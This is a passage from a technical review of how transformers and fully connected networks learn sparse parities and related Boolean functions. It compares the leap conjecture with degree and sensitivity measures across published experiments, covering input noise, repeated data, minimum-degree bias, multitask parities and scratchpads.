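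For sparse functions, average sensitivity is the least useful of the three measures. It stays constant as $d$ grows in every row except full parity, and its ranking of the functions depends on whether it is normalized. With four bits, the staircase scores 10 and the parity 4. Dividing by each function's variance to put both on the same scale reverses the order, with the staircase at 2.5 and the parity still at 4.

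The last function in the table shows how weak learning differs from full learning. Its globality degree is 1 because $z_1$ alone gives a good deal of information about the label. With $k = 6$ and $d = 100$, learning $z_1$ reduces the squared error from 2 to 1 after about a hundred steps, but by the leap conjecture the other term takes about $10^8$ steps. This function would count as easy in a test that checks only whether a transformer beats chance. Abbe and colleagues suggested in their 2024 paper that a "globality leap" could extend their measure to full learning, but left this for future work.

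## Training transformers on one hidden subset of bits

The simplest test of the theory on a real transformer uses a single parity of $k$ bits as the whole target. The leap conjecture predicts about $d^{k-1}$ training steps, most of them on a plateau. This test can't show that leap is the right measure of difficulty, because the leap, degree and average sensitivity of a lone parity are all $k$. Comparing a parity with the AND of the same bits is more informative, since both have degree $k$ but AND has leap 1.

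### Parities of two to four bits

In 2022, Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on fresh random examples of sparse parities, with $d$ = 10, 20 and 30 and $k$ = 2, 3 and 4. Most were fully connected networks or single neurons with unusual activation functions, and one was a simplified transformer. A network passed if, at some learning rate, at least five of 25 runs classified all 8,192 test inputs correctly. Every kind passed at every size within 100,000 steps.

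The transformer trained with Adam over a narrower range of settings than most of the other networks, and it needed batches of at least 16 examples. Most of the others also learned with plain SGD on one example at a time. A larger transformer, with vectors of 1,024 numbers, learned a three-bit parity at $d = 50$ over a wide range of batch sizes.

These results show that transformers can learn small sparse parities with ordinary training, but they test the predicted time only loosely. For $k = 4$ and $d = 30$, the conjecture gives about 27,000 steps, up to constants. A run of 100,000 steps with batches of 16 uses 1.6 million examples, so learning within that limit is consistent with many different growth laws.

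The prediction of a plateau was more accurate. Almost all the architectures stayed at chance level for a long time before their error fell rapidly. Barak and colleagues name wide fully connected networks with polynomial activations as the exceptions.

At small $d$, convergence times grew as $d^{\alpha k}$, where $\alpha$ is a small constant that depends on the architecture. At larger $d$ the exponent rose. Barak and colleagues suspect this happens because the weights drift from their starting values before the model has trained on enough examples to identify the hidden bits. The rise doesn't necessarily count against the leap conjecture. The calculation behind the conjecture uses steps of size about $d^{-k/2}$, which shrink as $d$ grows, so a learning rate that works at $d = 10$ may be too large at $d = 40$.

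Barak and colleagues found evidence that training does not work by guessing supports at random until it hits the right one, which could also take about $d^k$ steps. With random guessing, some runs would succeed almost immediately, but none did in a million runs. Random guessing would also go faster in a wider network, which has more neurons to guess with. When they widened fully connected networks to as many as three million neurons, the convergence time stopped improving beyond a certain width. Neither this experiment nor their experiments on reusing a limited set of examples included transformers. The experiments on reusing examples used a fully connected network with 100 hidden neurons.

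### Parity compared with AND

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared the predictions of seven theories with the behaviour of trained transformers. Six of the theories concern what a transformer could compute or communicate with suitable weights, and the seventh is Hahn and Rofin's sensitivity theory. Both sparse parity and sparse AND are easy under all seven, since each depends on only a few fixed positions. The paper did not test leap complexity, so its performance here is inferred from the published results.

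The model had four layers, four attention heads per layer and vectors of 256 numbers. Altabaa and colleagues trained it with AdamW, a variant of Adam, for 2,048 steps with batches of 256. They used six input lengths from 8 to 256 bits and five training sets of 256 to 65,536 examples. They ran each combination with five random seeds, for a total of 25 runs per input length. A task counted as easy if at least one of the 25 runs at 256 bits reached 90% on a scale where chance is 0, which for these tasks means 95% correct answers.

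The transformers learned sparse AND and OR efficiently. Sparse parity was also graded "easy", but at each length of 64 bits or more, at most one run in 25 succeeded, so the grade depends on a single successful run at 256 bits.

Leap complexity ranks the two tasks in the right order but doesn't explain why the gap between them is so large. The graded task has only two hidden bits, and the leap conjecture gives leaps of 1 and 2 the same exponent.

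The rough estimate for a single attention head that feeds a feed-forward layer, $d^{2(k-1)}$ examples, fits the gap better. For a two-bit parity at $d = 256$ this is about 65,000 examples, while AND should need few, because each of its bits correlates with the label on its own. The whole run could use at most 524,288 examples, counting repeats, which is only eight times the parity estimate before constants and logarithmic factors are included. This explanation is tentative because the estimate ignores most of a real transformer. Training may also have been too short, since Barak and colleagues allowed up to 100,000 steps, about 50 times as many as this run.

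The two tasks also had different input distributions. To make both labels equally common, Altabaa and colleagues set each bit to 1 with probability 0.71 for the two-bit AND, 0.29 for the OR and 0.5 for the parity. Each hidden bit in the AND then has a correlation of about 0.59 with the label when both are written as ±1, compared with 0.5 for uniform bits. The bias therefore made AND slightly easier but can't account for most of the gap. A three-bit target would be a sharper test, since the conjecture then gives $d^2$ steps for the parity and $d$ for the AND. They also trained on three, but their grades are for two hidden bits.

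A separate experiment suggests that the obstacle at 256 bits is finding the hidden positions rather than computing their parity. Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of 8 to 32 bits, with the two hidden bits always in the same positions near the beginning, and then tested them on longer inputs. At least one of the 27 combinations of model size and positional encoding they tried produced a model that computed the parity correctly at 256 bits. Extra bits make the search harder during training, but they did little harm once this model had learned which positions mattered.

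Listing the relevant positions in the input didn't make parity easy either. In another task, each example ended with a list of two or three positions, which varied between examples, and the label was the AND, OR or parity of the bits at those positions. The transformers learned the AND and OR versions at 16 to 64 bits, depending on the version, but did not learn the parity version. A likely reason is that one of the listed bits alone helps to predict an AND but predicts a parity no better than chance. The difficulty is similar to the one that leap describes, although the theory doesn't cover this task because the support isn't fixed.

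The models failed to learn full parity even at $d = 8$. Only 256 inputs of this length are possible, yet with 65,536 training examples, accuracy on the training data was between 49.7% and 59.1% across the five seeds. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the main barrier is optimisation rather than generalisation, since the models couldn't fit even their training data. As in the experiments that Hahn and Rofin cite, sensitivity predicted the results on full parity better than globality did.

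Across all the tasks, predictions that a task was hard were correct much more often than predictions that a task was easy. Theorists usually show that a task is easy by constructing suitable weights by hand, but training may never find those weights.

### Fresh examples compared with repeated ones

The leap conjecture applies to training on fresh examples. The arguments about reusing examples suggest that it might reduce the number of distinct examples needed to learn parities, but not the computation. *Sometimes less is more*, which draws on more than 50,000 training runs, suggests that reuse helps more than this. With the same number of training steps, a small GPT-style transformer trained on repeated data learned parities that it could not learn from fresh data.

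The main model had three blocks, 20 attention heads per layer and 320-dimensional vectors. It trained with AdamW on batches of 256, at a learning rate of 0.0001. Half of the input bits were relevant, so $k = d/2$ for even $d$. These parities are not sparse in the theory's sense, because $k$ grows with $d$ and the number of possible supports grows exponentially, from 924 at 12 bits to 48,620 at 18. The results are therefore evidence about training on parities in general, but they can't confirm or refute an exponent that assumes fixed $k$.

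In one set of runs, training always lasted at most 10,000 steps. In another, the limit was $1.25N$ steps, so that the model went through its data about 320 times whatever the number of distinct examples $N$. These are the average accuracies for 18 bits, nine of them relevant:

| Distinct examples $N$ | Training accuracy, 10,000 steps | Test accuracy, 10,000 steps | Training accuracy, $1.25N$ steps | Test accuracy, $1.25N$ steps |
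|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 240,000 | – | – | 100% | 100% |
| Fresh at every step | 50.0% | 50.0% | – | – |

In 10,000 steps, the model memorised a training set of 2,400 examples without finding the rule, and it could not fit a training set of 80,000. It did best with 8,000 examples, which were enough for perfect test accuracy at 16 bits, although they cover only about an eighth of the possible inputs. It did worst on fresh data, staying at chance for every length from 12 bits up.

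More data helped when training lasted long enough to use it, so longer training reversed the ranking. With 80,000 examples and 100,000 steps, the model learned the 18-bit task perfectly, so it had failed after 10,000 steps because it was still on the plateau. With 240,000 examples and 300,000 steps, it learned parities of up to 20 bits.

The row for 8,000 examples shows roughly how noisy the averages are. Both budgets come to 10,000 steps there, so the two test accuracies, 75.7% and 70.5%, come from the same setting. Differences of about five points in the partly learned cases may therefore be noise.

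*Sometimes less is more* argues that varied data slow the transformer down even when the number of passes stays the same. Its evidence is the 22-bit task, where training accuracy was 90.4% with 24,000 examples but 77.1% with 240,000, despite ten times as many steps. But training accuracy is a poor measure of progress on the parity, because a model can also raise it by memorising, which is easier with fewer examples. Test accuracy rose from 59.7% with the smaller set to 70.2% with the larger one. The results with a fixed number of steps are stronger evidence of a slowdown, because both training and test accuracy fell to chance as the data set grew.

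With 12-bit inputs, the model reached 100% test accuracy when trained on a fixed set of 24,000 random examples, but stayed at 50% when given fresh examples at every step. This makes it unlikely that small data sets help because they repeat each example more often. There are only 4,096 strings of 12 bits, so the fixed set contains nearly all of them. In 10,000 steps with batches of 256, the model is trained on each string 625 times on average, whether the examples are fixed or fresh.

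A fixed set and a fresh stream differ in how evenly the strings occur. In a fixed set of 24,000, some strings appear three times and others nine, and this imbalance lasts throughout training. In a fresh stream, the counts even out. The fixed set therefore gives every parity a small accidental correlation with the label, of about $1/\sqrt{24{,}000} = 0.0065$. A large leap requires certain correlations to be exactly zero, and in a fixed sample they almost never are. This can't be the full explanation, since the accidental correlations are just as large for irrelevant bits as for relevant ones. But it suggests that a lasting imbalance matters more than repetition itself.

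That agrees with Liu, Edelman and colleagues (2026), who, according to *Sometimes less is more*, explain that small data sets speed up training through repetition and sampling bias. The paper also cites Charton and Kempe (2024), who found that transformers learned some algorithmic tasks faster from repeated examples than from a larger set used once.

These results are consistent with the statistical query bound. At 16 bits there are 12,870 possible supports, and a run of 10,000 steps processes 2.56 million examples, which is easily enough for an exhaustive search. The transformer was surprisingly inefficient at using fresh data.

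Fully connected networks, by contrast, did better with more data over the same 10,000 steps, and one learned the 22-bit parity from 80,000 examples. A very small one, with about 2,000 weights, reliably learned parities of up to 18 bits from fresh examples, while a transformer with about 40,000 weights had difficulty learning 8-bit parities. Abbe and colleagues expected training time to scale in the same way across architectures, but a comparison at one training budget can't show whether the transformer's training time has a different exponent or only a much larger constant. The training conditions also differed. Only the transformer had dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and its learning rate was a third of the other network's. Tripling the transformer's learning rate did not remove the advantage of smaller data sets.

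### Noise in the inputs and labels

Barak and colleagues found that their networks still made progress on parities when some labels were randomly flipped, and sometimes reached perfect accuracy. They take this as evidence that the networks don't learn parities without noise by a method like Gaussian elimination, which fails when labels are noisy.

In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) computed each label from a clean string of bits, then flipped each bit with probability $p$ before showing the string to the model. They tested whether a model trained only on these noisy strings would give the right answers on clean ones.

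For a parity, input noise is equivalent to label noise, because flipping an odd number of hidden bits reverses the label. The correlation between the label and the parity of the noisy bits is $(1-2p)^k$, and the number of examples needed grows as one over the square of this correlation. With $k = 4$ and $p = 0.1$, the correlation is about 0.41, so the learner needs about six times as many examples as it would without noise. At $p = 0.2$ it needs about 60 times as many. By this reasoning, noise at a fixed rate changes the constant in the leap prediction but not the exponent.

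Peters and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads its input one token at a time, on a four-bit parity at $d = 20$. The two did about equally well on clean data. With noise, many runs of both failed, but the transformers succeeded more often. The experiment shows that transformers can learn a noisy sparse parity, but it used only one value of $d$, so it doesn't show how the amount of training needed grows with $d$.

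The difference was clearer on majorities of an odd number of bits. The targets included the majority of five bits among 20 and among 40, and each training set had 2,000 noisy examples. At modest noise levels, the median of 300 transformers did better than the best of 300 LSTMs and came close to the highest accuracy the noise allows. These targets were easier than the four-bit parity, even with more irrelevant bits, which fits the theory because they have leap 1.

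*Sometimes less is more* compares transformers with fully connected networks on parities whose labels were correct 60% to 100% of the time. The transformers were less sensitive to noise than the fully connected networks but more sensitive to the length of the parity. The fully connected networks often memorised the noisy labels. Only the transformers were trained with dropout and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), which may explain some of the difference.

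The robustness did not extend to most other functions. Peters and colleagues drew 3,200 random functions of five to eight hidden bits, and the transformers generally failed to learn them from noisy inputs. Like functions with randomly drawn coefficients, nearly all of these have leap 1. Noise doesn't change the leap, because it multiplies the coefficient of a term with $j$ bits by $(1-2p)^j$, which is nonzero when $p$ is below one half. If difficulty depended only on the leap, the transformers should have learned these functions easily.

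Another cause of the failures is that the best predictor for noisy inputs is a different function from the one that generated the labels. Suppose that the label is the AND of two bits and each bit flips with probability 0.3. Even when both noisy bits are +1, the chance that both clean bits are +1 is only $0.7^2 = 0.49$. The most accurate guess is therefore always "no", so minimising error on noisy data does not lead a model to learn AND.

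The experiments support this explanation. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy validation data with little overfitting, so they had learned to predict the noisy data. They recovered the original function only when it was nearly the same as the best predictor on noisy data. The two are identical for parities and odd majorities, but not for even majorities. At $p = 0.32$, the transformers typically failed to recover the majority of four bits among 30 (counting ties as a yes), although this function has the same leap as the majority of five bits.

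Sometimes two functions predict noisy data almost equally well. Bhattamishra and colleagues (2023), whose work Peters and colleagues build on, found that transformers tend to learn functions of low sensitivity, more so than LSTMs do. Peters and colleagues therefore constructed a target for which the best predictor on noisy data was a different function, barely more accurate than the target itself but much less sensitive. The transformers learned the less sensitive function. When the loss also rewarded sensitivity, they could learn the target, but only if the reward had roughly the right strength. The LSTMs also failed to learn the target, because they overfitted their training data.

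The leap theory predicts how long training takes to find the hidden bits, assuming that the data favour the target over every other function. This assumption doesn't hold in the failures on random functions, so they aren't evidence against the predicted training times. But a transformer can fail to learn a leap-1 function for reasons other than too little training.

### Measuring the exponent for transformers

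None of these four studies establishes whether a transformer's training time grows as $d^{k-1}$. Barak and colleagues come closest. They made rough estimates of the exponent for every architecture at $k$ = 2, 3 and 4, using only $d$ = 10, 20 and 30. For a single parity, the leap equals $k$. They also plotted finer measurements for selected networks, including transformers. Their paper predates the leap conjecture and compares training times with the $d^k$ of the statistical query bound.

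Between $d = 10$ and $d = 30$, $d^3$ grows 27-fold and $d^4$ grows 81-fold, but the two are not easy to tell apart because powers of $d$ are poor approximations at such small sizes. The number of possible four-bit supports rises from 210 to 27,405, a factor of about 130. A learner that checked every support would therefore appear to have an exponent of 4.4 instead of its true exponent of 4, an error nearly half as large as the difference between the two predictions.

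The later studies don't fill the gap. Altabaa and colleagues tested up to 256 bits, but their graded parity has $k = 2$, and they recorded whether training succeeded within a fixed budget, not how long it took. *Sometimes less is more* changes $k$ with $d$ in most of its runs. One incidental set of runs kept $k = 4$ while the total number of bits rose from 14 to 20, and the extra bits made little difference except when data were scarce. Over that range the conjecture predicts only a threefold increase in training time, which is easy to miss when comparing final accuracies.

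A direct test would be to train the same transformer on fresh examples at several larger values of $d$, tuning the learning rate separately for each, and count the examples needed to reach a fixed accuracy. For a three-bit parity, each doubling of $d$ should multiply that count by four if the exponent is $k-1$ and by eight if it is $k$. For a four-bit parity, the factors are eight and sixteen.

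## Targets that mix easy and hard terms

A target with several terms can show whether leap or degree governs learning, which a lone parity cannot. In the 2021 experiment by Abbe and colleagues, a residual network, in which each layer adds its result to the output of the layer before, learned the ten-bit staircase term by term but did not learn its last term alone. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for a transformer, or results from training one on any other target built to have a chosen leap. The evidence comes from experiments with other purposes, and some of the closest ones used only fully connected networks.

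### The lowest-degree function that fits the data

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied what networks do with inputs of a kind that never occurred in training. Take the target $z_1z_2$ and leave out every training input in which both bits are −1. On the three remaining combinations,

$$z_1z_2 = z_1 + z_2 - 1,$$

so the training data can't tell the product from the sum. On the missing inputs the product is 1 and the sum is −3. Any blend $(1-\alpha)(z_1+z_2-1) + \alpha z_1z_2$ also fits the training data perfectly, and the value of $\alpha$ after training shows how much of the product the network has kept.

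Their main transformer had 12 layers and attention in both directions. They trained it with Adam on the squared loss, using every permitted input at $d = 15$. Averaged over ten runs, $\alpha$ was close to zero. They got a similar result for the target $z_1z_2 - 1.25\,z_2z_3 + 1.5\,z_1z_3$, training only on inputs where $z_1z_2z_3 = 1$. On those inputs the product of any two of the three bits equals the third, and the transformer learned a weighted sum of single bits. A third target was the sum of fifteen three-bit products arranged in a ring. One combination of three neighbouring bits was missing from the training inputs, so one of the products could be rewritten with pairs and single bits. The transformer learned the rewritten version, even though it broke the ring's symmetry.

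Abbe and colleagues call this a minimum-degree bias. The network ends up near the function that fits the training data with the least weight on high-degree parities. They prove this for random features models, which keep a random first layer fixed and train only the output weights, but the evidence for transformers is experimental. In a random features model, a neuron's squared coefficient on a given $k$-bit parity is typically of order $d^{-k}$, so producing that parity requires output weights whose squares sum to order $d^k$. Gradient descent from zero finds the fit with the smallest weights, which at large $d$ is the one of lowest degree.

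These findings are about where training ends, and they don't establish that a transformer fits low-degree terms first. The leap also can't explain why a transformer learns one of two functions that agree on every training input, because both have the same correlations with the label there and therefore the same leap. Leaving out inputs also changes the leap. Without the (−1, −1) inputs, $z_1$ averages 1/3 and has a covariance of 4/9 with the label, so a target that has leap 2 on uniform bits has leap 1 in training, and degree and leap both predict that the single bits are learned first.

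Transformers do not always show this bias. Abbe and colleagues tested a transformer with causal attention, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier ones, and no positional embeddings. The target was a product of two bits among 16, with one of the two frozen at +1, so the lowest-degree fit was the other bit alone. In two of eight placements, the transformer kept about half of the product ($\alpha$ = 0.55 and 0.47). In the other six, $\alpha$ was at most 0.15. With positional embeddings, the largest $\alpha$ was 0.17.

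The number of irrelevant bits also matters. With none, the two-way transformer almost recovered a four-bit parity from data in which one of the bits never changed, but adding a few brought the bias back. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) describes a similar exception. A transformer trained on the AND of all its input bits learned that function even though the last five bits were constant in training and a lower-degree function would have fit the training data without them. The paper's explanation is that the AND of all the bits is easier for a transformer to represent. Abbe and colleagues regard such results as boundary cases, which seems fair for sparse functions, since they have many irrelevant bits. The bias may also fail when the inputs are integers instead of bits (Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe, *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, 2024).

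In a staircase experiment, the bias means that a network can learn easy terms in place of a hard one if they fit the training data equally well. Suppose a network learns a ten-bit parity by training only on inputs with at most three −1s. A function of degree three then fits all the training data. By a theorem of Abbe and colleagues, this function's mean squared error on uniform inputs is at least $\binom{9}{3}^2 = 7{,}056$, even though the labels are only ±1. If the training data instead consist of uniform bits over the whole input space, easy terms cannot replace hard ones and can affect only how long the hard ones take to learn.

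### Easy tasks that share bits with a hard one

Under the leap conjecture, an easy term speeds up the learning of a hard one if the two share bits. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) ran a related experiment on fully connected networks in *On the creation of narrow AI*. Each input had 64 random bits and four control bits. If only one control bit was on, the label was the parity of four of the random bits, with a different four for each control bit. If all four control bits were on, the label was the parity of all 16 of those random bits.

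Forty networks with two hidden layers trained on the four small tasks and the combined task in equal shares. Of these, 27 learned the combined task within two billion examples, usually needing no more than 200 million. None of 40 networks trained on the combined task alone learned it within two billion examples. A fifth of the mixed examples came from the combined task, so a typical successful network needed at most 40 million examples of that task, a fiftieth of the two billion that were not enough on their own.

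The leap conjecture gives the same ranking. A 16-bit parity alone should take about $d^{15}$ steps, or $10^{27}$ at $d = 64$. If the control bits are ignored, the small tasks have leap 4 and should take about $d^3$ steps, or 260,000. Once the network has learned the small tasks, the combined parity contains no new bits.

Michaud and colleagues suggest a different mechanism, in which the first layer computes the four small parities and the second combines them. Depth helped, but 19 of 40 networks with one hidden layer also learned the combined task in the mixture, though more slowly. Michaud and colleagues point out that part of the mixture's benefit therefore doesn't come from composing earlier features in later layers. The leap account could plausibly explain that part, because the small tasks have already strengthened the weights on all 16 bits. Small tasks on *other* bits would again be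 the control.

### Easy features on separate bits

*Sometimes less is more* tests transformers on the opposite case, where the easy and hard parts share no bits. The input consists of six groups of bits, and half of the bits in each group are relevant. The parity of the relevant bits agrees with the label 60% of the time in five weak groups and always in the sixth, strong group. The weak groups have 2, 4 or 6 bits each, so their parities are one to three bits long, while the strong parity is one to seven bits long.

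A majority vote of the five weak parities is right 68% of the time, and doing better requires the strong parity. The weak parities don't reveal which bits the strong parity uses, because any incomplete set of those bits is independent of the label and of all the weak groups. Leap theory therefore predicts that learning the weak parities won't make the strong one easier to learn.

It also predicts very little harm, by a calculation made here for the squared loss. Let $f$ be the best prediction from the weak parities alone. The label equals the strong parity, so the remaining error $y - f$ has a correlation with it of

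$$\mathbb{E}[(y-f)\,y] = 1 - \mathbb{E}[f^2] \approx 0.83.$$

The gradient towards the strong parity is about 17% weaker. The noise also shrinks slightly, and the number of examples needed rises by only about a fifth. Cross-entropy gives the same figure because its gradient has the same form for two labels.

With 8,000 training examples and up to 100,000 steps, the transformer and the fully connected network began to have difficulty at the same sizes. The last two columns give the number of ways to choose the strong parity's bits from all the random bits in the input, excluding constant padding.

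| Bits in each weak group | Longest strong parity learned | Shortest one not learned reliably | Candidates, learned | Candidates, not learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 of 12 bits | 7 of 14 bits | 74,613 | 346,104 |
| 4 | 4 of 8 bits | 5 of 10 bits | 20,475 | 142,506 |
| 6 | 4 of 8 bits | 5 of 10 bits | 73,815 | 658,008 |

Larger weak groups went with a lower limit on the strong parity. They also add bits, which increases the number of candidates for the strong parity. That number alone separates the successes from the failures, so active blocking by the weak parities is not needed to explain them. In the single-parity runs, the same transformer, with the same number of examples and a tenth of the steps, learned a parity with 12,870 candidates and partly learned one with 48,620. Counting candidates is a crude measure of difficulty, but by this measure the weak parities made the search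 no harder than their extra bits alone would have. Both networks fitted about 99.9% of their training examples, and the paper attributes the failures at this scale to a lack of data.

With fresh examples at every step, the fully connected network improved throughout, while the transformer often did worse than it had with 8,000 examples. *Sometimes less is more* attributes this to the transformer's strong preference for simple functions, which it says makes hard features difficult to learn when shortcuts are present. But the same transformer had stayed at chance on fresh examples of a single six-bit parity among 12 bits, with no shortcut in the data, although those runs lasted only 10,000 steps. There was no control run in which random bits replaced the weak groups.

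The paper's experiments with two groups of bits are closer to that control. One group had eight bits, and its parity agreed with the label 85% of the time. The other had 6 to 12 bits, and its parity agreed with the label between 50% (pure noise) and 100% of the time. With at least 80,000 examples and a number of training steps that increased with the data, the transformers came to rely on the more predictive parity in every case, even when it was the longer one. An easy parity on separate bits did not keep them from finding a six-bit one.

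The results were worse with five nested features, each more predictive and harder to find than the last. Voting was useless because of how the errors overlapped, and no network came close to full accuracy. A small transformer trained on 8,000 examples got about 78% right, far more than any fully connected network trained on that many, but transformers trained on larger data sets never fitted even their training examples. There was no control, so the hard features' own difficulty could also explain this.

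So there is no sign that easy features on separate bits help, and no good evidence that they block learning. Transformers did give up a hard function for an easy one in the noisy-input experiments of Peters and colleagues, but there the easy function predicted the training data about equally well. In the six-group data, the weak parities mispredict almost a third of the labels, so they are a poor substitute.

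### Many separate parities under one smooth curve

Multitask sparse parity separates the target's terms further. Michaud and other co-authors introduced it in a 2023 paper on why loss falls smoothly as models grow. Control bits select one of many parities, and some parities come up much more often than others. The main result, as Michaud and colleagues recall it, is that the network learns the parities at different times, depending on their frequency, while the average loss follows a power law. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) treats each parity as a separate skill. Only one skill is active on any input, so different skills are uncorrelated, and the correlation between a skill and the model's output measures the model's strength on that skill.

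Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, show how the smooth average arises. They trained a fully connected network on 64 two-bit parities, with frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The loss on each parity dropped sharply, but the drops were spread over about 13,700 steps, so the average loss took about 23 times as many steps to fall as the loss on a typical parity. The network generally learned more frequent parities first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. In a separate run with 60 functions, learning time was almost exactly inversely proportional to frequency, so each function needed roughly the same number of its own examples.

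The leap is 2 for all 64 of those parities, so it doesn't predict the order in which they are learned, which depends on the constants in front of the power of $d$. The loss curve can therefore be smooth even if every term has a plateau. The precise power laws are less certain. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) trained networks on the same kind of task and found that no setting of Adam made the measured exponents match the predicted ones precisely.

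Frequency can even reverse a learning order that looks like a staircase. Minniti and colleagues built pairs of tasks in which the parent was a two-bit parity $p$ and the child was the NAND of $p$ and another two-bit parity $q$, which is true unless both $p$ and $q$ are true. In their account, learning the parent makes the child easier to learn, but more frequent tasks get more of the training signal. When the child was 1.1 times as frequent as the parent, none of the 96 children was learned before its parent. At twice the frequency 7 were, and at five times the frequency 73 were.

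The Fourier expansion makes this less surprising. Apart from signs, the NAND equals $(1 + p + q + pq)/2$, so the child contains $p$ as a term with coefficient 1/2. Its leap is 2, the same as the parent's, so the parent doesn't have to be learned first. Each example of the child provides half as much signal about $p$ as an example of the parent, so the turning point should be somewhere above a frequency ratio of 2, as observed.

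All these timings come from fully connected networks. For transformers, Peters and colleagues report only that the models could learn multitask sparse parities from noisy inputs, a task on which LSTMs failed. Minniti and colleagues studied a transformer on a different task, turning digits into English number names. Their method split the model's progress into 13 components, most of which appeared in separate ranges of training steps between about 250 and 1,500. That resembles learning in stages, but number naming has no known leap to compare the stages with.

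### Degree order against leap order

The target proposed earlier for separating the two orders was

$$z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4 + z_5z_6z_7.$$

A learner should fit $z_5z_6z_7$ before the four-bit term if it learns in order of degree, and after it if it learns in order of leap. The NAND experiment shows that frequencies and coefficients can change the order when $d$ is moderate, so a single run could mislead. Measuring the time taken to fit each term at several values of $d$ is safer. The table's degree order is based on the number of examples that a method with fixed features needs.

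| | Time for $z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | Time for $z_5z_6z_7$ | Second time divided by first, when $d$ doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap order | $d$ | $d^2$ | doubles |
| Degree order | $d^4$ | $d^3$ | halves |

The choice of loss shouldn't affect the leap prediction. As with a target that is a single product, no function of the label can reveal one or two of the bits in $z_5z_6z_7$ without the third, so cross-entropy over several tokens doesn't let the model learn the product in smaller steps.

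Replacing $z_5z_6z_7$ with $z_1z_5z_6$ would also test the overlap condition. The degree is still three, so the swap should make no difference to a learner whose training time depends only on degree. But only two of the bits are new, so the conjectured time falls from $d^2$ to $d$, which at $d = 50$ is from 2,500 steps to 50, ignoring constants.

In a similar test, a 2023 simulation, fully connected networks took about as long to learn a nine-bit term as a five-bit one. Whether transformers would do the same is an open question, and their minimum-degree bias is a reason not to assume so. In the experiments that showed this bias, transformers ended up close to the solutions of a random features model, a method with fixed features for which the difficulty of learning a term depends on its degree. Testing this would take only a small run, since Barak and colleagues have already trained a transformer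 to learn a three-bit parity at $d = 50$.

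## Adding intermediate steps, easier examples or a teacher

If large leaps make sparse functions slow to learn, breaking a leap into smaller ones should speed up training. An experimenter can do this without changing the final target by having the model write out partial results before its answer, training it on easier examples, or training it on another network's predictions. These interventions often work very well, but they also change the information in the labels, so the smaller leaps may not be the cause of a speed-up.

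### A four-bit parity in four steps

Take the parity $z_1z_2z_3z_4$ of four hidden bits among 100. Instead of training a model to give only the answer, train it to write four tokens:

$$y_1 = z_1,\qquad y_2 = y_1z_2,\qquad y_3 = y_2z_3,\qquad y_4 = y_3z_4.$$

The first three tokens form a scratchpad, or chain of thought, and the last token is the answer. In the usual training method, called teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have generated different ones.

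Each token after the first is the product of the token just before it and one input bit, both of which the model can already see. On its own, $y_4$ is uncorrelated with every individual bit, pair and triple of the input. But $y_4$ equals $z_4$ when $y_3$ is +1, and $-z_4$ when $y_3$ is -1. A learner that sorts the examples by $y_3$ can therefore find $z_4$ by testing single bits, instead of searching through 3.9 million sets of four. Under the leap conjecture, this would reduce the number of training steps from about a million to about 100.

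The four scratchpad tokens are also the terms of the staircase $z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4$. A network trained on the staircase gets only their sum as a label, while the scratchpad gives each term separately.

The scratchpad's new labels help because each depends on only one unknown bit, given what the model already sees. The scratchpad also provides four labels per example instead of one, but four times as many labels can't explain a ten-thousandfold speed-up. Direct training isn't slow for lack of labels, since about 40 are enough to identify the hidden bits.

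A good control would be a scratchpad of the same length that multiplies four irrelevant bits and then gives the true parity. It would have the same number of labels, but the last step would still have a leap of four, so the theory predicts no speed-up. None of the scratchpad experiments described here includes this control. The scratchpads in those experiments also reduce the degree of each step to two, so their success can't show whether leap or degree was the obstacle.

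Strictly speaking, the leap is not defined for these steps, because the scratchpad tokens depend on the input bits. In 2024, Abbe and colleagues extended their globality degree to this case by taking its largest value over all the steps. The running products reduce the globality degree of a $k$-bit parity from $k$ to 2.

### Training with a scratchpad

They tested the running products on the parity of the first half of the input bits, with $d$ as large as 400. There are about $10^{119}$ ways to choose 200 bits from 400, too many to search directly. With the scratchpad, a GPT-2-style transformer with 10 million parameters learned the parity at every size they tried, in all ten runs per size. The number of steps varied from run to run but stayed low.

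The same paper describes a scratchpad for the cycle task, in which the model follows the edges from one of the two named vertices and lists the vertices it passes. Each step then needs only about three tokens, and the transformer learned the task easily even as the cycles grew. But a model trained with this scratchpad on six-step paths failed on twelve-step paths. A modified version, the inductive scratchpad, hides everything except the input and the latest step, and a model that used it handled the longer paths.

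An inductive scratchpad also made full parity learnable. After 2,000 training steps on strings of up to 30 bits, scattered among 60 positions, the model gave good answers for strings of 50 bits and, in some runs, 55. The transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained directly could not learn full parity even for eight bits. The models and training conditions differ, but the gap is so large that the scratchpad is probably the main reason for it.

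In all these experiments, the training data contained the correct intermediate steps. Abbe and colleagues don't expect a scratchpad to help a transformer trained from scratch if training scores only the final answer. They conjecture that such a transformer can efficiently learn to do better than chance only on tasks of constant globality, the same limit as without a scratchpad, and they prove that it can't do so on the task with three cycles. The intuition, which also fits the leap account, is that the model at first writes tokens unrelated to the hidden bits. Because the final answer is uncorrelated with any small set of input bits, it gives almost no signal about which tokens would be more useful. For parities of fixed size, the conjecture leaves open whether an unsupervised scratchpad could lower the exponent of $d$.

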